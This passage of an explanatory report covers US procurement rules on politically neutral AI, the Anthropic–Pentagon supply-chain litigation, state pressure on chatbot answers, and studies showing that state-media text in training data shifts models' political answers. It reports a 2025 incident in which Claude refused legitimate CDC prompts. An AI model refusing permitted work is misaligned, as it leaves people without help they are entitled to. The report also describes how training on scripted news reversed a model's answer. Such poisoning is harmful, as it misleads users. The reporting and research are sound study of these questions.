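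| Order, July 2025 | Models "shall be truthful" | No favouring of dogmas "such as DEI"; no intentional encoding of judgments, with an exception | Termination after time to fix the problem; vendor pays decommissioning costs |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Same as the order | Same as the order, without "such as DEI" | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct the problem |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness | DEI named again; exception missing | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; no cap on costs |
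| GSA draft, June 2026 | Contractor must "ensure" truthfulness | DEI removed; methods of embedding judgments listed | Same suspension right; contracting officer sets a cap on costs |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual answers | No general ban; tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Suspension "at any time"; costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, but not when a contractor only uses one internally. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the long-term contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. Contracting officers may also add it to other existing contracts.

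### Departments with wording of their own

Agencies must still follow the order and the OMB memo, so departments have to put the principles into their contracts even though GSA's clause is softer. Some departments have written their own terms.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, contains the most direct rule on default narratives in any of these texts. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, a system's "default responses" must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for systematic bias and check every year that the system still complies. If officials find material bias, the contractor must propose and carry out a remedy at its own expense, including changes to the model if necessary. If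 it fails to do so, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or record the failure in the contractor's performance history.

A strict reading of this rule can conflict with truth-seeking. The answer that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election puts the contrary view at a disadvantage, but the truth-seeking principle requires it. The clause does not specify which principle prevails. It applies only where AI is a predominant part of the purchase, and it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

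The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, told acquisition leaders that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. Tenaglia attached three templates, which officials can adapt to the risk of a purchase. The first helps the requesting office choose which documents to demand, the second lists what bidders must submit, and the third supplies contract language. The Pentagon therefore still asks vendors to show that they meet the Unbiased AI Principles, even though GSA has removed the list of principles from its own clause.

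A vendor that sells the same model to several departments may have to promise reasonable efforts in one contract and neutral defaults in another. If it wants one set of internal rules for all its federal work, it is safest following the strictest contract.

### The case for setting a standard

Any buyer may specify what it wants, and the government has a better reason than most to want a nonpartisan tool. Its staff serve people of every party, and they may use the same assistant to summarise public comments or draft replies to citizens. The order distinguishes purchasing from regulation and says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. A company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell to federal agencies.

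Hidden political tuning is also a real concern. A few lines in Grok's system prompt changed its political answers in 2025, and users could not always see those lines. The order's main example is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. The order does not name the model, but the description matches Gemini. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024. It had wanted Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that was plainly wrong. Users saw the results but could not see the instruction or training behind them. A buyer who had asked for system prompts and bias tests might have found such a fault before delivery.

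David Sacks, the White House adviser who designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, said GSA would write contract language holding models to "a standard of truthfulness", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The October clause fairly closely matches that description. Some critics of the neutrality terms accept the need for testing. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias".

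### What vendors and lawyers objected to

GSA's June draft drew more than 75 comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no current LLM can guarantee truthful answers, since all of them sometimes invent facts. A contractor could therefore have breached the draft clause without doing anything wrong. The coalition asked GSA to require commercially reasonable effort instead, and the final clause largely does so.

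The coalition also called "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective terms that nobody could test. Two contracting officers might read the same answer about policing and disagree about whether it was partisan. GSA removed these terms from the contractor's duties, but officials can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", which McSherry said could mean very different things to different people. Officials might refuse to work with a company because they consider some content ideological. The contractor must still supply, on request, its methods for testing compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles, although the clause no longer lists those principles.

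The tests caused a separate dispute. Under the March draft, the government did not have to reveal its benchmarks or methods, and Baker Botts objected that a vendor could not challenge them before officials acted. In June, GSA offered to reveal them if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. Keeping some test questions secret is sensible, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass, and Hickok notes that companies already do this with popular benchmarks. But that does not justify keeping the standard secret, since the government could publish it with a few sample questions and withhold the rest.

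Another complaint is that the order treats only one side's ideas as dogma. Its opening section calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it, but names no ideology from the right. A vendor checking a model for bias would naturally start with answers about race and gender, and might never check for a slant in the other direction. OMB and GSA both removed the DEI example from their later texts, but neither could amend the order, and the Pentagon says its templates directly support the order.

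Baker Botts raised a related problem. Some state laws require companies to test whether their systems discriminate between demographic groups, and officials might treat that testing as ideological. The firm also warned of liability under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover triple damages from anyone who knowingly bills it falsely and lets employees and other private parties sue on its behalf. They filed 1,297 such cases in the 2025 fiscal year. If neutrality is a material condition of payment, each invoice for a slanted model could in theory be a false claim. The risk is uncertain because, as the firm notes, the Supreme Court has held that calling a condition material does not by itself make it so. The softer duty in the final clause probably reduces the risk further.

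Companies that build products on other developers' models objected to answering for training they did not control. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, a data analytics company, called the assumption that they should "fundamentally flawed and irrational" and urged GSA to withdraw the whole rule. The final clause gives these companies some relief. It applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and the main contractor must use its best efforts to vet them but remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

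GSA capped decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, where the June draft had left a blank for the contracting officer to fill in. But it also widened the government's right to suspend a model by removing the condition that tied a suspension to an unresolved problem. The wider right may add little in law, because federal contracts usually let the government end them for its own convenience. In practice, though, an official who dislikes a model's answer can suspend the model without proving that the contractor broke a promise.

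Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the final text offers less opportunity for political use than the drafts but still leaves a little room for an official "to force the hand of a vendor".

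Hickok objects that officials have not enforced the rules against a favoured supplier. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its statements about "white genocide" and the Holocaust. In March 2026 Grok was still widely used across the federal government, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok saw no sign of them. Many suppliers also had contracts that predated the memo. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable and, at the latest, before extending them.

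### One model or two?

The purchasing rules would matter much more if they changed the models that the public uses, because ChatGPT's consumer users far outnumber the federal workforce. That could happen if a developer sells agencies the same model it offers everyone else. Training is expensive, so a company has little reason to repeat it for one customer. If a department found a slant and the developer corrected it by changing its training examples or reward scores, the correction would carry over to every product built on the new model. GSA's final clause covers how a contractor trains a model as well as how it configures one, and the Energy Department can demand adjustments to the model itself. A developer might also adjust its next general model before any official complained, much as film-makers removed scenes they expected the Pentagon to dislike.

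Alternatively, the developer could leave the public model alone and give agencies a separate version. The cheapest way is to add a system prompt, a filter or a restricted set of search sources for federal users. The March draft would have made this easy, because officials would have tested the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A vendor could have passed with a federal system prompt while its consumer product kept the old one. The same draft would have reserved any model that a contractor fine-tuned specifically for the government for the government's exclusive use, so the contractor could not have sold it to the public.

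Low prices favour the cheap method. In September 2025 xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI charged $1. That revenue would not justify training a separate model. The penalty for failure would also be small, since a quarter of a 42-cent order is about ten cents. Companies presumably accept such prices to gain users and prestige, and they may fear losing those more than the contract itself. That fear could lead a developer to change its shared model too, if it thought officials would judge the company by what ordinary users post online.

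Different versions of one model can give different default answers. When the *New York Times* tested Grok, the business version was more neutral than the public one, which had political system prompts. This test is not evidence of compliance with the order, because the prompt changes it examined followed complaints from xAI's owner and came before President Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025.

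Outsiders can test a consumer model before and after its developer signs a federal contract, but they would struggle to find a comparison because few large American developers have stayed out of the federal market. In March 2026 the government's AI platform listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft as suppliers. Several of these companies had also promised the general public political even-handedness, so a more balanced answer might have nothing to do with purchasing. The timing of a change would be only limited evidence of its cause. By early December 2026 the GSA clause had been in effect for less than seven weeks, too short for most changes in training to show, but developers had known about the order for more than 16 months.

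The federal side is even harder to examine. Hickok writes that the public cannot see the "government versions" that companies may have supplied, or the results of any official tests. GSA's clause will produce some records, because a contractor must tell the government within seven days of any material change that materially increases output bias or makes answers less truthful. But the contractor decides whether a change qualifies. A contractor that altered a model to please an official would presumably regard the change as reducing bias, so this rule would not require it to report the change.

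## Can officials penalise a developer for how its model behaves?

Purchasing terms matter only to developers that want government customers, but officials can investigate almost any company. In the United States, a state attorney general demanded internal records from four AI companies over an unflattering answer about President Trump. The Pentagon went further in 2026 and barred Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused a contract term. Although that dispute was about how the military could use Claude rather than what Claude tells people about politics, it matters for default answers because two federal courts disagreed about when the government may punish a developer.

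### Letters and subpoenas

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to the request "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Trump last. Bailey's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, calls the answers deeply misleading and points to Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. The chatbots had instead cited the slur "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, according to *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA.

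In the letters, Bailey demanded that the companies explain whether their algorithms treated political viewpoints differently. He also demanded all internal records on how they selected or censored inputs, and documents explaining why their models appeared to deliberately rank Trump low. Bailey did not tell the companies what the ranking should be, but they could easily infer that ranking Trump higher would have avoided a letter.

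Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer protection law, on the theory that a company deceives its customers if it advertises a neutral chatbot and supplies a slanted one. This theory is easier to argue against developers that publicly promise even-handedness. But a ranking of presidents is a judgement that the user asked for, so a court could not find it false as it could a wrong date. Bailey also warned that the companies might lose the federal legal protection for websites that host other people's content. That protection may not cover text written by a company's own model, so the warning may have had little force.

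Representative Jim Jordan had earlier subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Bailey, by contrast, was himself an official complaining about chatbots' answers.

Other demands concerned safety. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others for better safeguards, citing harm to vulnerable users (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025). In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, not on political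 slant (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, October 2026). Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic had warned the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. A consumer protection case could therefore change a model's answers even if nobody at the agency had objected to its politics.

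AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump in September 2026. The terms Reuters reported that December cover safety teams, outside auditors and internal controls, but not model outputs.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for military customers to allow work such as offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system finds and attacks targets without a human decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million with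 both prohibitions in place.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Pentagon officials replied that military decisions belonged to them. They also worried about how exceptions would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request one.

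On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

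Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to the armed forces. Within days, the Treasury, the health department and several other agencies moved to cut off access to Claude.

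Hegseth did not sign the formal determination until 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The commercial damage began before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A developer facing losses of that size might well change its model rather than wait for a ruling.

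### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Hegseth had relied on two supply chain laws. Congress assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in the Northern District of California. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute.

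Anthropic's main claim was that the government had retaliated against it for speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. It had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

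Lin found that the government had not proved this. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology one day after Amodei's public statement. Michael wrote in his four-page memo, which contained the government's whole rationale, that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The company's restrictions had existed for two years, and no one had treated them as a security risk. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the "all lawful uses" term would not have removed the supposed danger.

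The memo described Claude as a black box that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The Northern District of California noted that the government had not answered Anthropic's evidence on this point. Once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users type. Each new version is a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind.

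Lin also held that the measures went beyond the statute. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and does not let the defence secretary ban contractors from unrelated dealings with a supplier. Lin further held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalty took effect, and noted that the Pentagon could still buy from another supplier.

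### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly than the law in the California case. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use.

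Anthropic argued that this language was about hostile actors. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to mean arrange or control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to allow, neither of which requires a bad motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

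In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into its model, Claude. It said the company blocks help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and trains Claude to follow a constitution whose principles include avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. It added that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch" for a model already in use. The majority answered that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each of which Anthropic would shape in training.

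An Anthropic executive had also added to officials' doubts by questioning a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the questioning made officials wonder whether the company might cause its software to stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use.

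The record on refusals is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. The government's briefs in California repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers, and according to the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident shows that training meant for the public can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic would obstruct the military on purpose. Purpose did not matter, however, under the majority's reading.

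The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Its argument, which the American magazine Reason reproduces at length, was that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the term. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still made a $200 million agreement with it. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. The judges thought Hegseth's post was mostly about the refusal, despite what they called its "flourishes".

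This explanation and Lin's are hard to separate, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it publicly in the same statement. The Pentagon's earlier tolerance supports the majority, while the complaints about the press in the memo support Lin. A company that had refused privately would be a useful comparison, but Hegseth told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised its concerns. The two courts also judged different measures. Refusing a military contract term may explain an exclusion from military supply chains, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

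### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone and did not decide the First Amendment question. Whitford (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex that she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

In dissent, Henderson read the same words as the majority, but as a group. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts commonly assume that a general word in that position shares the character of the specific ones before it. Henderson concluded that the Act covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The legislative history supported this reading because it suggested that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. A company that publishes its restrictions, negotiates over them and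 offers to help the customer move to another supplier is not deceiving anyone.

Henderson also objected to the consequences of the majority's definition. Any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would present "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes the same objection and says the ruling treats openly stated licence terms as sabotage.

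The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary". But that phrase settles only who can present a risk, not what they have to do. The disagreement over "manipulate" is more evenly balanced. Frazier (2026) sides with Henderson in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary while Congress's statements pointed to a narrower threat.

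| Question | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority | Judge Henderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, on risks from an "adversary" | The 2018 Act, on risks from "any person" | The 2018 Act |
| Does it cover Anthropic's conduct? | No | Yes, whatever the motive | No, because it requires subversion and deceit |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, and any error in the timing was harmless | Not addressed |
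| Was the penalty retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed the refusal of a contract term | Not addressed |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

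Meanwhile the exclusion remains in force, and its effects are much the same as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described in April after the first rulings. Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon, and contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors can still use Claude for other work, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition does not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. Read literally, it might even cover a developer that trained its model to give both sides of a question when an intelligence agency wanted a firm answer. The Pentagon would still have to find a risk to national security and explain why no milder measure would work, which would be difficult if the complaint were about how a model ranked presidents. The First Amendment reasoning could have wider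 effects, because if refusing a contract term is not speech, an agency that dislikes a model's political answers could write the answers it wants into a contract and attribute any exclusion to the developer's refusal to sign. Whether the agency could lawfully demand such a term depends on older cases about government money.

### Paying for speech and threatening it

The First Amendment restricts the government less when it funds an activity than when it regulates one. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped family-planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a federally funded programme. The Court held that the government could fund one activity and not another, and that the clinics could still discuss abortion in work they ran separately with other money.

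*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) concerned standards vaguer than most purchasing rules. Congress had told the endowment to consider decency and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when awarding grants to artists. The Court upheld this requirement, although it recognised that similar vagueness might make a criminal law unconstitutional. It also warned that the result could be different if officials used grants to punish viewpoints they disliked.

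Conditions on government funding become unlawful when they control what recipients say outside the funded work. Congress required organisations that received funds to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some organisations feared that this would alienate the people they were trying to help. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck the requirement down. The government could decide what its money paid for, but this condition also affected what organisations said outside the funded work, because they could not profess a belief there and stay neutral elsewhere.

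Officials can also apply pressure without a contract. Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, allegedly told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, would amount to a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade others to reject it, but they may not use threats of government action to make a private company suppress it.

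*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, shows how difficult such pressure is to challenge. Missouri, another state and several social media users had sued federal officials for urging platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed their request for an injunction because none of them had standing, the right to bring the case. The platforms had their own moderation policies, and the plaintiffs could not show that the officials, rather than those policies, had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more. In a 2025 press release, Bailey presented the letters about Trump's ranking as a continuation of this lawsuit, although the letters put the same kind of pressure on technology companies over content that Missouri had objected to in the lawsuit.

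### Three ways to demand a different answer

A rule limited to a government-only version of an assistant is the easiest to defend. When the Energy Department asks for neutral default answers in the system its staff use, it is buying a tool for its own work, and the developer can offer the public something else. *Rust* supports that arrangement, and *Finley* suggests that loose wording would not necessarily make the rule unconstitutional. The rule is most open to challenge in how officials enforce it. The First Amendment gives contractors some protection from losing work because of their views, so an official who used a neutrality clause to end a contract over the chief executive's newspaper interviews could lose in court, though a vaguer clause would make that motive easier to hide.

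A rule for the public product is much harder to justify. Suppose an agency would buy only from developers whose consumer chatbots described a disputed election as the president does. The condition would control what the company told millions of people who had nothing to do with the contract, much as the HIV funding rule controlled what organisations said in their other work. An agency could try to avoid this problem by setting terms only for the model it buys. If the developer sells everyone the same model, the change reaches the public too, but the government can reply that the company could have made a separate version. A court might judge that reply differently depending on whether a separate version required only a different system prompt or training a second model.

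Without a contract, the government would need a regulation or some other legal power over the developer. Missouri's consumer protection theory is the closest example. States may punish false advertising, and a company that secretly tuned its model to favour a party while advertising it as neutral could be liable. But an attorney general who decides which ranking of presidents counts as neutral is using the law to enforce a personal opinion.

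A private threat is the clearest violation of the three and the hardest to prove. If an official called a developer and hinted that an investigation would end once an answer changed, *Vullo* would give the developer a strong claim. But the developer would have to be willing to sue, and changing the answer would usually be cheaper than suing. Even if it proved a violation, it might not receive compensation. The case against Vullo failed in 2025, after returning to the lower courts, because an appeals court found that the law had not been clear enough at the time to make her personally liable.

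A user who received the altered answer would be in a worse position than the developer, because *Murthy* would require the user to trace the change to the official, and the developer could have had several reasons of its own for making it. Lin could rule for Anthropic largely because the president and the defence secretary had posted their complaints online and an under secretary had put some of them in writing. If an official complained by telephone instead, a judge would have much less evidence.

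### Is an assistant's answer speech?

These arguments are strongest if the First Amendment protects a model's answers as somebody's speech, which US courts have not settled. Neither Anthropic ruling needed to decide this, because both courts considered the company's public advocacy, which is clearly speech, rather than the text Claude produces.

Those who argue that the First Amendment protects developers compare them to editors. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer that chooses training text, writes a behaviour specification and rewards the answers it prefers also applies its own standards, arguably more thoroughly than a platform that only ranks posts. Users also have an interest, because the First Amendment protects a right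 to receive information, and that right may not depend on whether a human wrote the information.

The opposing argument is that nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular answer or knows what they will be. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a platform still expresses its own views if it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit that the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide had brought against the chatbot company Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech.

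The D.C. Circuit's account of Claude could help developers, even though Anthropic lost. The majority emphasised that the company deliberately trains values and restrictions into each version, and an editor's claim to protection depends on that kind of control. But a developer that relied on this argument would also supply evidence that it "manipulates" its model in the sense that allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic.

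## Can a state shape answers without dealing with the developer?

A government can influence an assistant without a contract, a licence or a threat if it supplies enough of the text that the assistant uses. It publishes its own account on many websites, usually free of charge, and removes text that contradicts it or punishes the people who publish it. Programs called crawlers then copy what remains in bulk for training and search. A government can do all this without any interest in AI. China was scripting newspaper articles for its own citizens long before ChatGPT existed.

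### From scripted news to training data

The Llama experiment, in which Chinese state news reversed a model's answer about autocracy, is one of six linked studies that Waight and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. They first measured how much state text a developer would pick up from the web. They compared the roughly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared enough five-word sequences that human readers generally suspected copying.

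Overall, 1.64% of documents matched, but among those that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather stayed near the average. There were about 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news website, so most of the state's wording had reached the collection through other sites that repeated it. A developer that excluded the official newspapers would still have trained on most of that wording.

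The researchers found that commercial models completed phrases typical of state media at least as often as common phrases from the ordinary Chinese web, so the models were probably trained on state media text. That doesn't show that the text affected the opinions they express, since a model can complete a slogan that it would criticise if asked.

The Llama experiment tested the effect directly by training separate versions of the model on scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and ordinary web pages. GPT-4o then judged whether each version answered questions about China more favourably than the original model. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text shifted answers in this direction, but scripted news shifted them the most.

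When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy, while the one trained on unscripted news answered no but described the political system as a hybrid. Training on scripted news also changed answers in other languages, most of all in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

### Kinder answers in Chinese

If state text has influenced commercial models too, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated each pair of answers into a single language so that judges could not tell which language each was originally written in. Nine research assistants picked the answer that was more favourable to its subject. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about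 China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, where guessing would produce about 50%.

With an AI judge and a larger set of questions, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the larger gap. Several models also treated Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

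The researchers found the same gap with questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, including 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of political conversations in Chinese, half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a text for work, while only 30% wanted information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore reach readers through texts that users present as their own.

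To test whether the pattern extends beyond China, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Local media probably supply much of what a model learns about politics in such a language. The researchers asked 4,941 questions about these countries in the local language and in English, then compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers favoured the government more, relative to the English ones. In the freest countries, there was little difference or the local-language answers were slightly harsher. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages do not simply produce more favourable answers about every country.

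This is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, in how much their citizens write online and in what those citizens dare to write. Waight and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations for each of their studies' results, some more benign, and argue only that state media control best explains all six together. They do not know how commercial developers train their models, and nobody can examine a version of ChatGPT that never learned from state text. A developer could also close the gap between languages by secretly translating every question into English, but the model would still have learned from the state text.

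Most of the original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated three of the studies on the newest models available at publication. Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Newer models also finished the state phrases much more often than the older ones. The team did not repeat the Llama experiment on a current model, so the causal evidence still comes from small, older models.

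### State media in 136 countries

A dataset from October 2026 covers far more governments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identified 118 million articles from known state and public media in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models. The articles are in 114 languages. The paper's definition of state media includes editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC, so the dataset also records whether the government controls each outlet. The table shows some of the languages in which state media make up the largest share of all web pages.

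| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
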